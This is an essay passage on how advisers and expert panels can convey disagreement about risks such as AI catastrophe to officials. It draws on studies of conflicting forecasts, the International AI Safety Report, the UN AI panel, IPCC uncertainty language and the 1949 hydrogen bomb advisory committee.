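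Treating the two cases differently can be rational. Take the earlier example of a safeguard that eliminates a risk at a cost equal to 5 percent of the damage. If the experts agree on a range of 0 to 20 percent, with every value equally likely, the average risk is 10 percent and the safeguard is worth buying. The average is the same if half of them say 0 and half say 20, but finding out the true risk first is then worth more. With the shared range, there is a one-in-four chance that the risk is below 5 percent, in which case skipping the safeguard would save an average of 2.5 percent of the damage, so finding out is worth about 0.6 percent of the damage. With two equally credible camps, there is an even chance of saving the full 5 percent, so finding out is worth 2.5 percent, four times as much.

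### Do people prefer vague experts to quarreling ones?

Michael Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) describes three studies in which people compared two equally believable sources who contradicted each other with two who agreed on a vaguer but equally informative message. People generally preferred the pair who agreed and thought the conflicting sources less credible. When the outcome was bad, however, their preferences split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was very likely they preferred the conflicting pair, perhaps because one of those sources still offered some hope. The kind of outcome did not affect how credible they found the sources. People facing a disaster may therefore be willing to hear from experts who disagree, without trusting them any more than they otherwise would.

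Insurers are a better test for an adviser's purposes because their job is to price other people's forecasts. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and even more when the uncertainty came from experts giving conflicting estimates rather than agreeing on a range.

The American follow-up was less clear. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 insurance professionals, about two-thirds of them actuaries, to imagine covering 1,000 homes against a disaster that would cost $100,000 per damaged house. Two firms that model risks supplied the probabilities. Each insurer priced three cases, one for each hazard and each kind of forecast, in random combinations. The average yearly premiums (geometric means,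 which limit the influence of a few huge answers) were:

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Both kinds of uncertainty raised prices, by 25 percent for the shared range and 30 percent for conflict, but the difference could have been due to chance. For fires, the insurers charged less for conflict than for the shared range, and that difference was just statistically significant.

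Simple averaging could also account for the 25 percent. The midpoint of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer who averaged the two figures would charge 25 percent more than for a known risk of 1 percent, even with no dislike of uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they put the expected loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250, so what they count as aversion includes $125 that comes from averaging. The medians are better evidence that insurers were doing more than averaging. The median premium was $1,925 when the firms disagreed, close to the $2,000 an insurer would need if the more pessimistic firm were right, and $1,500 when the firms gave the same range.

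The insurers' opinions of the two firms also depended on the hazard. For house fires, all of the insurers thought both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1 percent, but only 60 percent did when the firms gave conflicting estimates. For hurricanes, conflicting estimates didn't change the insurers' opinions of the firms, and about half of the insurers found it odd that two firms would agree on a precise figure. The insurers had decades of claims data on fires and knew that hurricane forecasts depend on the choice of climate model. Predictions about AI are much more like hurricane forecasts, so an official who understands why the experts disagree may not think less of them. The adviser should explain why they disagree before giving the numbers.

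### Experts who sound certain

An expert who claims to be sure may get more attention than the evidence deserves. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine a gamble that could lose them €1,000, and found the certain loss each student considered equally bad. When two experts both put the chance of losing at 10 percent, that certain loss averaged €146. When both said the chance was between 0 and 20 percent, the average rose to €221. But when one expert ruled out a loss and the other put the chance at 20 percent, it fell to €102.

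The students treated the same range of numbers like a known risk of 19 percent when the experts agreed on it and 6 percent when they disagreed. A second experiment, with 63 students in Rotterdam, showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The gap largely disappeared near the middle of the scale, where neither expert was certain.

Baillon and colleagues conclude that people give extra weight to whoever expresses certainty, in this case the expert who said there was no risk. This would also explain why the American insurers did not react the same way, since neither of their firms said zero. However, the direct evidence is thin, and all the losses were imaginary. When the researchers asked the Rotterdam students for their own probabilities, the answers stayed close to the midpoint, averaging 91 percent when the experts said 80 and 100.

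If the effect is real, it matters a lot for advice about rare catastrophes. A skeptic who tells a president that AI poses no risk of extinction could reassure him much more than one who puts the risk at one in a thousand, although the two have nearly the same opinion. Advisers who notice this will be tempted to round their estimates down to zero or up to certainty. Asking every expert what would have to happen for them to be wrong is an easy precaution.

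### How policymakers use forecasts

Most experiments on advice use students or the general public, but a few have used officials. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, reports a test of 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators, at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. Each gave probabilities for how much the world would warm by 2100. The researchers then showed them the major climate models' forecasts for a particular path of emissions and asked for their probabilities again.

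About 19 percent adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly and another 61 percent moved toward them, but most stayed closer to their first guesses than to the forecasts. Some may have doubted that countries would follow the emissions path, which would be a reasonable ground for caution, but the question was not about that. The 140 business students who took the same test started with similar beliefs and moved further toward the forecasts. The active negotiators moved least, perhaps because they did not want to contradict their countries' positions.

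The format of the forecasts affected policymakers' answers. Some policymakers saw only the average and a box covering the middle 90 percent of the models' predictions. Others also saw the outliers, and a third group saw a dot for every model. The third group's answers were closer to the models' forecasts for three of the four temperature bands, and they rated the display no less credible than the plain box, even though it showed the disagreement in more detail. Format had no effect on the students, which is a good reason to test a briefing on officials before relying on it. Because the models' predictions formed a single spread, the study provides little evidence about how negotiators would react to experts split into two hostile camps.

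Officials also tend to ignore how precise a result is. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, questioned 400 people, most of them at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank or at workshops the banks ran. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. They spread probabilities over the possible effects of a program to get children into school, saw new results that the researchers had varied at random, and then revised their answers. The ideal revision is

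new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new result − old estimate),

where *k* = *V*/(*V* + *S*), *V* is the variance of the person's old belief and *S* is the variance of the new result. If the two are equally uncertain, *k* is one-half. If the new result has four times the variance, *k* falls to one-fifth.

The participants treated shaky results and solid ones too much alike. They also changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. As a result, they ended up overconfident, with 95 percent ranges 31 percent narrower than they should have been. The three groups did not differ significantly in these biases, but the policymakers had started out more confident than the researchers while knowing less about the programs. People paid more attention to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave the number of participants in a study instead of the equivalent margin of error. Similarly,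 an adviser on AI could say "three experiments on last year's models" rather than "moderate confidence".

Officials may still want evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues measured what Brazilian municipal leaders would pay to learn research findings, and showed that the leaders valued them. But when experts disagree, people may take from the mixed findings what suits them. According to *How people update beliefs about climate change*, people who strongly believed in man-made warming changed their views far more in response to news that it would be worse than expected than to news that it would be milder, and doubters did the reverse.

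### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Many officials fear that the public will stop believing experts who admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure alone, on a subject such as migration or global warming. Others read the same figure with a numerical range or a statement that it might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This supports giving the public ranges, as long as the experts agree on them.

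Open disagreement seems to do more damage. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty in the same year and found that error ranges and probabilities usually had positive effects or none, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects. In an earlier survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. If a president publishes a minority opinion, opponents will probably quote it.

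Announcing a consensus does less than its advocates sometimes suggest. Across 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, a single message about scientific agreement raised people's estimates of that agreement by about half a standard deviation, but raised their belief in the underlying fact by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. In a later experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, the standard message about climate change slightly increased belief but had no direct effect on support for public action. These messages described a consensus that existed. An AI panel that announced one before its members agreed would risk its reputation for a small gain.

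### Messages about AI

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is already causing. In 2025 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, which Huber summarized for the University of Zurich. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. A government can therefore warn the public about the long-term danger without making people less worried about bias or lost jobs.

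Consensus messages may also work for AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI research, but only indirectly, by making people see more agreement among scientists and feel more hopeful. The messages were about AI's benefits, and it is easier to find scientists who agree on those.

Other recent evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterward, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. People who attend such an event are hardly typical of the public, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the format contributed.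 Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that an argument for safety rules worked with focus groups on both sides when it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children. That finding is useful to campaigners, but it doesn't show how people respond to a panel that cannot agree. Neither do the larger experiments, which varied the danger or the consensus rather than the split among experts.

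### What carries over to a head of government

The participants in the pricing and gambling experiments knew only their experts' numbers, whereas a president usually knows who the advisers are, what they got wrong last time and who pays them. Eisenhower could also question Rabi about the rival scientists and tell both groups to meet, which the students in Paris could not do with their experts. When two experts differ because they have defined the danger differently, a good staff can work that out in a week and so resolve much of the conflict.

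The stakes also differ. An insurer can charge a little more for uncertainty and spread the loss over many policies, but a president deciding whether to stop nuclear tests or restrict AI research has few intermediate choices, gets one try, and must defend the decision to allies and voters. A president averse to conflicting advice might therefore delay, or look for one more adviser to break the tie, and none of these experiments measured either response.

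The officials' reluctance to give up their first opinions probably carries over to heads of government. Policymakers showed it more strongly than students did, and heads of government have even more reason to be confident and more people around who agree with them. The appeal of certainty may carry over too, since an adviser with ten minutes in the Oval Office has a strong incentive to sound sure. Staff can correct for both tendencies if they want to.

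### One range or two camps

How an official sees the evidence may also matter. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, offered people a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble for as much as $120. In conflicting gambles, two sources gave different chances of winning, such as 25 and 75 percent. In ambiguous gambles, the chance was somewhere between the two. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that, in choices of this kind, people treated conflict and ambiguity alike when comparing each with the sure payment. When they had to choose between a conflicting gamble and an ambiguous one with the same numbers, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. These gambles involved gains, and Smithson's results suggest that the preference would be weaker for losses. But officials often compare two reports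 directly, and they may favor the one that gives a single range simply because it looks tidier.

If the earlier panel, split evenly between 0.1 and 20 percent, were estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, the adviser could write that "experts estimate the risk at between 0.1 and 20 percent". The minister may then picture cautious experts who all think the risk is somewhere in the middle. If the adviser writes instead that the panel has split into two camps, the minister may decide that one camp is incompetent, assume the worst case as many insurers did, or side with whoever sounds surest. Only the second description is accurate for this panel, so the adviser should use it and explain the reasons for the split in the same paragraph. Before sending it, the adviser can give each version to a few of the minister's staff and ask what they would recommend. If the recommendations differ between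 versions, the wording is influencing the decision, and the minister should see both.

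## Writing a consensus report

Wording is harder for a panel writing a consensus report than for an adviser writing alone, because nearly every member has to accept each sentence. Members may most easily accept sentences that tell the minister little. How often a panel settles for such sentences depends a good deal on who drafts the text, who may object and who resolves disputes.

### The rules of the AI Safety Report

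The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) set out public rules for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. The government said the rules drew on practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments.

The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on the report's scope. The rules forbid policy recommendations, which would probably have been the hardest subject for the contributors to agree on. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition covered.

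Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. In 2026 outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to the senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and the nominees on the expert advisory panel. Reviewers' suggestions are not binding.

If panel members disagree about the text, Bengio and the secretariat first try to bring them to consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides what the text will say. The panel then sees a near-final draft, and any member who still disagrees may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must also state where experts in the wider field agree, and explain where and why they don't.

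The IPCC gives governments much more power. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence. Delegates go through each summary line by line. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to call the science dubious later, but it can also hold out for a weaker sentence. A full cycle takes six or seven years. Bengio's team can publish every year because one person can end an argument, but no government has committed itself to the result.

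### Who has used the right to differ?

The interim version of the first *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) included two notes under the heading "Differing views", both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee. He thought the tone was excessively negative and worried that policymakers would take the outlook to be bleak whatever anyone did. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the spread of information, as well as the use of human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission.

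Seoighe's two notes were about tone and coverage, and neither disputed a finding. Yet the 75 contributors said in the same document that they disagreed on questions "minor and major" about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and how to reduce the danger, and none of those disagreements was attributed to a named contributor.

One reason is that the rules give only the advisory panel the right to differ, although some of the sharpest disagreements are among the writers and senior advisers. The senior advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. An official would learn a lot from a page on which each of them marked the sentences he would have written differently.

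Neither the January 2025 edition nor the 2026 edition has a section for differing views, though a panel member could have noted one in a footnote instead. It isn't clear that the right to note a differing view still exists. The 2024 rules applied to the first report and called for a review before any further one. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) confirms that the first full edition followed them. In July 2025, with the second edition on the way, the UK Government was still presenting the 2024 rules and had updated only the list of panel members. The 2026 edition describes its review process without mentioning any right to note a differing view. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the panel members all accepted the text or no longer had a formal way to object.

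A country can also leave the panel, and readers of a consensus report may not notice. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition leaves it off the list of nominating countries without explaining why.

### How the 2026 report describes disagreement

The chapter on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly," Bengio and colleagues write. Some consider these scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm could be.

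This is accurate, but it doesn't show how greatly opinion varies or how many experts hold each view. The two positions are also compatible, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might call it implausible and still think it deserves attention. The writers could have cited numbers. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 10 percent. These figures have the weaknesses of such surveys, but so does "varies greatly", which is also less informative.

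The chapter is much better on causes. The writers trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. An official can turn this into questions for each camp, because

P(loss of control) = P(capable) × P(harmful tendency, if capable) × P(opportunity, if both),

if we assume that a system with all three would succeed. Suppose a worried expert answers 80, 50 and 50 percent, which makes 20 percent overall. A skeptic answers 20, 5 and 10 percent, which makes 0.1 percent. The answers are invented, but they show how a 200-fold disagreement can come from three smaller ones, of fourfold, tenfold and fivefold. Here the widest gap is over how capable systems will tend to behave, so that is where the official should look first for evidence.

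The most useful passage on disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long research projects, forecasters raised their estimates to 18 percent. Bengio and colleagues don't say which group this was, but it was presumably the superforecasters, because the specialists' estimate was already 20 percent.

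Both groups think the acceleration unlikely, but neither thinks it negligible, so the dispute is narrower than the opening words, "Experts disagree about whether", suggest. The month-long projects are a warning sign that a government could monitor. Someone who accepted both superforecaster figures could not consistently give that warning sign more than a 44 percent chance, since 18 percent of 44 percent is already about 8 percent.

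The writers report "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely" for AI progress to 2030, and set out four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In the slowest, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help. In the next, it is a useful assistant. In the third, it completes many professional computer tasks that take people a month. In the fastest, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work generally. The writers explain how each scenario might happen, for example through a shortage of data or a breakthrough in algorithms.

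The report calls all four scenarios plausible but gives no probabilities. Officials should still check whether a policy would work in every scenario, but that won't tell them whether to fund one that helps in only one scenario. For example, a retraining program might cost $1 billion and save $10 billion in the fastest scenario and nothing in the others. It is worth funding if the fastest scenario has more than a 10 percent chance, but "plausible" could mean 2 percent or 40 percent.

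A text with more than 30 writers also needs someone to check that the numbers agree. The key points of the chapter on future capabilities say the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A few pages later the figure is roughly 3,000-fold, assuming fivefold growth each year. Three years of fivefold growth give 125 and five years give 3,125, so the two figures probably start from different dates. The report also says that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year, and that progress at the upper end of that range would cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. But four years of sixfold gains would cut it by a factor of about 1,300. An extreme case can drop out of a report this way without anyone having argued against it. A regulator who relied on the smaller figure could set a computing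 threshold that dangerous models would soon fall below.

### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The resolution that created the panel set no rules of procedure for it, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs must write them, according to Oweke. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

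Outsiders had suggested rules for handling dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the report include notes of dissenting opinions. An advisory council would try to approve the text by consensus and, if that failed, could approve it by a two-thirds majority. If the council used the majority vote, an official would at least know that up to a third of its members might have objected.

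The preliminary report that the United Nations published in July 2026 contains no named dissents. The members affirm a "broad consensus", but under the disclaimer no member is expected to endorse every point. They call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Readers can't tell which points some members rejected or how many members rejected them, so they don't know whether one member objected to a minor detail or fifteen objected to the treatment of catastrophe.

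The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but the report has a section on evidence gaps and none on disagreements. An evidence gap is something nobody knows, such as how AI affects workers in countries that nobody has studied, whereas in a disagreement, people with the same evidence reach different conclusions. A minister who hears of a gap will probably pay for a study, but can respond to a disagreement by asking each side for its reasons.

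In at least one place the panel resolved a conflict in the evidence too neatly. It reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel took this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But five months earlier, the AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues had described research in both the United States and Denmark that found no relationship between exposure to AI and overall employment, along with several other studies that found declines among young workers. The contrast may therefore reflect age or the studies' methods more than Danish institutions. The AI Safety Report left the conflict open, which was more accurate.

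The two reports also describe the same dilemma differently. According to the AI Safety Report, governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. The UN panel's summary mentions only the danger of waiting until it is too late. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres drew "a single lesson" from the report and told governments, "Do not wait." He may be right, but that lesson is easier to draw from a text that leaves out the case for waiting. In a United Nations press release (2026), Ressa also went further than the panel's text and called the risks on the present course "too high". This was her own judgment, but an official could easily take it for the panel's.

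The panel had only four months between its first meeting and its first report, and its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027. The panel's design may cause problems that outlast this tight schedule. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended that the UN involve governments deeply and take several years over each report, while a separate body assessed the risks of advanced AI every year. It warned that a purely scientist-led UN process could water down the material on risk without gaining the political legitimacy that governments bring. The UN chose a process close to the one Carnegie had warned against. The first report's material on risk isn't noticeably watered down, but no government has approved any of the report.

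### The IPCC's words for uncertainty

The IPCC has spent longer than anyone on the problem of wording. Its authors use a fixed vocabulary for probability, whose main terms since 2010 have been:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

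Separately, they state how much confidence they have in a finding, from very low to very high. They base this on how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far the experts agree (low, medium or high). The two judgments are most informative when they differ. When evidence is limited but agreement is high, the experts may share an untested assumption. Robust evidence with low agreement suggests that the experts disagree about what the evidence means, and an official should hear from both sides.

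Defined probability terms force a panel to be specific. It can't call a disaster "unlikely" without ruling out a probability of 50 percent, so members who think it is 50 percent will object before publication. But the terms cover wide ranges. Probabilities of 5 percent and 30 percent both count as "unlikely", and for a catastrophe that difference matters a great deal. A "likely" range may also leave a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it, which many readers forget.

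Readers don't necessarily use the table that defines a report's probability terms. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues showed 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. The answers were often far from the official meanings and tended to be less extreme. They were closer when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". An AI panel that adopts such a scale should print the numbers every time it uses a term.

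### The missing ice

A fixed vocabulary doesn't help if the panel leaves out the most worrying part of the problem. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, depending on emissions and the model. In 2001 it had projected 9 to 88 centimeters by 2100. A coastal planner who compared the upper figures could have concluded that the worst case had become milder.

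But the 2007 range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but models couldn't reproduce it, and the authors could not agree on how much further acceleration might add to sea level. The summary did mention the omission, gave an example in which faster flow would add 10 to 20 centimeters to the top of the range, and warned that larger values could not be excluded.

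Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton who has written for the IPCC, and three colleagues criticized the result later that year in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that the search for consensus had drawn attention to the outcomes that models could quantify, and that policymakers would remember the numbers and forget the caveat. They wanted the IPCC to give more weight to observations, evidence from past climates and theory where the models were poor, and to explore the full range of what experts thought possible.

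The IPCC had no accepted model to support an upper limit, and a wrong number could have done lasting damage to its reputation. Still, the criticism is convincing, because someone designing a sea wall has to choose a height, and if the experts give no figure for fast-moving ice, the designer will probably use 59 centimeters.

Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later studied why the authors gave no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that this was partly because of new observations, but that the way the IPCC had chosen the authors and divided them into writing groups had also made it harder to agree on a range of possible futures.

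The IPCC found better wording in 2021. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100. It added that a rise approaching 2 meters could not be ruled out, and labeled this "low confidence". Someone building a beach café can use the first range, and someone building a nuclear power station can plan for 2 meters. The authors only had to agree that nobody could rule out 2 meters, even if they disagreed about how probable it was.

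AI panels have a similar problem with recursive self-improvement. It could matter more than anything else in a forecast, and nobody has a good model of it. A panel that can't agree on its probability can still publish a forecast without it, describe how much faster progress would be with it, and give the highest estimate that a respected member will defend.

### Does a joint statement hide disagreement?

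The philosopher John Beatty thinks that consensus reports often hide disagreement among experts. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), he studied a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences convened in 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests was alarming the public. The panel had to advise on how much radiation people could safely receive. Its 1956 report recommended that people's reproductive cells receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of exposure) of man-made radiation by the age of 30.

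The members disagreed about how much genetic damage radiation would do, but they also worried that the public would stop listening to experts who quarreled. They had to weigh the benefits of a united position against those of describing their disagreement accurately. Beatty explains their agreement by arguing that a group can jointly accept a statement, and commit itself to defending it in public, without each member believing it. The public then hears that the experts agree on a dose, when they have agreed only on what to tell the public.

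One can reply that outsiders need exactly this. A minister can't look into forty minds, and wouldn't know what to do with forty slightly different opinions. A joint statement shows what specialists from rival schools are prepared to defend after trying to find fault with it. Suppose a draft contains a false statement, and each of *n* members independently has a probability *q* of spotting it and objecting. The chance that it survives is

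(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each of ten members has an independent 20 percent chance of objecting to a false statement, the statement survives about 11 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if only one member reviews it.

The filter works only if members object. If a wish for unity cuts each member's chance of objecting from 20 to 5 percent, the false statement survives 60 percent of the time. The published text looks the same in both cases. This makes it hard to refute Beatty's argument that the reasons a panel values unity also make its unity less informative. He and Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that a panel doesn't need unanimity to have authority. The quality of its discussion matters more, and a minority that keeps disagreeing can improve it.

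Beatty is right about estimates of danger, but his critics are right about most of what a panel writes. Bengio and colleagues state that AI systems sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and it matters little if a few contributors would have put this differently. Officials gain from knowing that people who disagree as much as Hinton and Narayanan worked on a text that treats it as established. But a joint statement about the probability of a catastrophe can hide the spread of opinion, which is much of what officials need to know. According to the 2026 disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, or even of Bengio, who is ultimately responsible for it. This is honest, but officials still don't learn what those views are.

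### Signs of a bad consensus

An official can look for signs that a panel agreed on words rather than on substance:

- The verbs commit nobody. The UN panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand could sign that, and so could someone who thinks it is one in two.
- "Some experts" believe one thing and "others" believe another, with no indication of how many there are on each side.
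- The range stops short of an estimate that a respected specialist has published, and the text doesn't explain why the panel rejected it.
- Something important is missing from a headline figure, and the reader has to find this out from a caveat elsewhere.
- The scenarios have no probabilities, and the panel doesn't say what evidence would make one of them more likely.
- The only recorded objections are about tone or coverage, although everyone knows that the members disagree about the danger.
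- The people presenting the report are much more definite than its text.

A vague sentence is only weak evidence that the panel disagrees, since sometimes nobody knows enough to be precise. The chair can check before publication by copying Sherman Kent, the intelligence analyst who asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by "serious possibility". Each member privately writes down the probability she thinks the key sentence conveys, and then her own estimate. If the members' readings of the sentence range from 20 to 80 percent, it needs rewriting. If they agree on what it means but their own estimates are far apart, the chair should print those estimates beside it. The exercise takes an afternoon, and if members refuse to do it, they probably agree less than they claim.

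## Recording majority and minority opinions

When members cannot agree on a sentence, they can put the majority's version in the main report and the minority's in a signed minority opinion. Officials then know who took each side, how many did, and why.

The chair should set the rules for dissent before anyone knows who will be in the minority. Any member who took part in the work should be able to dissent, including the writers. The AI Safety Report's rules gave the advisory panel, but not the writers, a right to a footnote. A dissent should dispute a particular finding or recommendation, and the member should have raised the objection during drafting, when colleagues could still change the text. One page is usually enough. Reviewers should check the dissent's evidence as strictly as the main report's, and the majority should get a few lines to reply.

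Because busy officials read summaries, a panel should put any dissent beside the finding it disputes. It should also mention the dissent in any summary or covering letter and state how many members support it. Hans Bethe's 1958 covering letter left out the CIA member's separate view.

### Eight advisers on the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Edward Teller and others wanted the United States to respond by building the "Super", a hydrogen bomb in which an atomic explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war.

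All eight accepted that the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it, and that this might take many tests. They also accepted that an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once the ignition worked, they agreed, the bomb's power would be limited only by what a plane or ship could carry, because deuterium was cheap and adding more of it made a bigger explosion.

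The Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. The area that a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as

area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3).

This gives about 20 to 100 times the area, the range given in the majority's statement. A hundred atomic bombs, well spread out, would therefore destroy nearly five times as much area as one Super with the same total energy. That helps explain why the members doubted that the Super would add much to American strength.

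All eight also hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, and thought it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort at that moment. But they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wanted the commitment to depend on how the Soviet government answered a proposal to renounce the weapon. Each side signed its own annex of about 400 words.

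The majority argued mainly from consequences. They thought the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage, and that American restraint might set an example. Their advice did not depend on what the Soviets did, because they thought an American program would not deter the Soviets and the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets ever used a Super.

Fermi and Rabi argued mainly that the hydrogen bomb was immoral. They believed its use would be close to genocide because nobody could confine it to a military target, and they called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The majority also warned of genocide. Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language but proposed a more flexible policy, in which the president would invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. A country that broke the pledge would need to test the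 weapon, and they thought existing instruments would very probably detect the test, even without inspectors. They did not say what the United States should do if the Soviets refused to join.

### What reached Truman

The Atomic Energy Commission attached the scientists' report to its memorandum to President Harry Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). The five commissioners had also split. Three opposed developing the weapon at that time, while Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and develop the weapon if that failed. But all five accepted a list of technical premises that included the better-than-even estimate. Because the scientists had kept their findings separate from their advice, Dean and Strauss could reject the advice and still use the findings.

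The commissioners summarized the scientists' opinions badly. They gave Fermi and Rabi one sentence, about the Soviet pledge, and left out their moral objection and their claim about detection. The majority had written that a super bomb "should never be produced", but the commissioners listed them in the memorandum as supporting a statement against it "at this time". Truman would have had to read the appendix to learn what his advisers thought.

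The appendix omitted the opinion of the committee's ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe. Two weeks before the meeting, he had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should not make one. The report mentioned his absence but not his letter, although he was the one member who might have dissented in favor of the Super.

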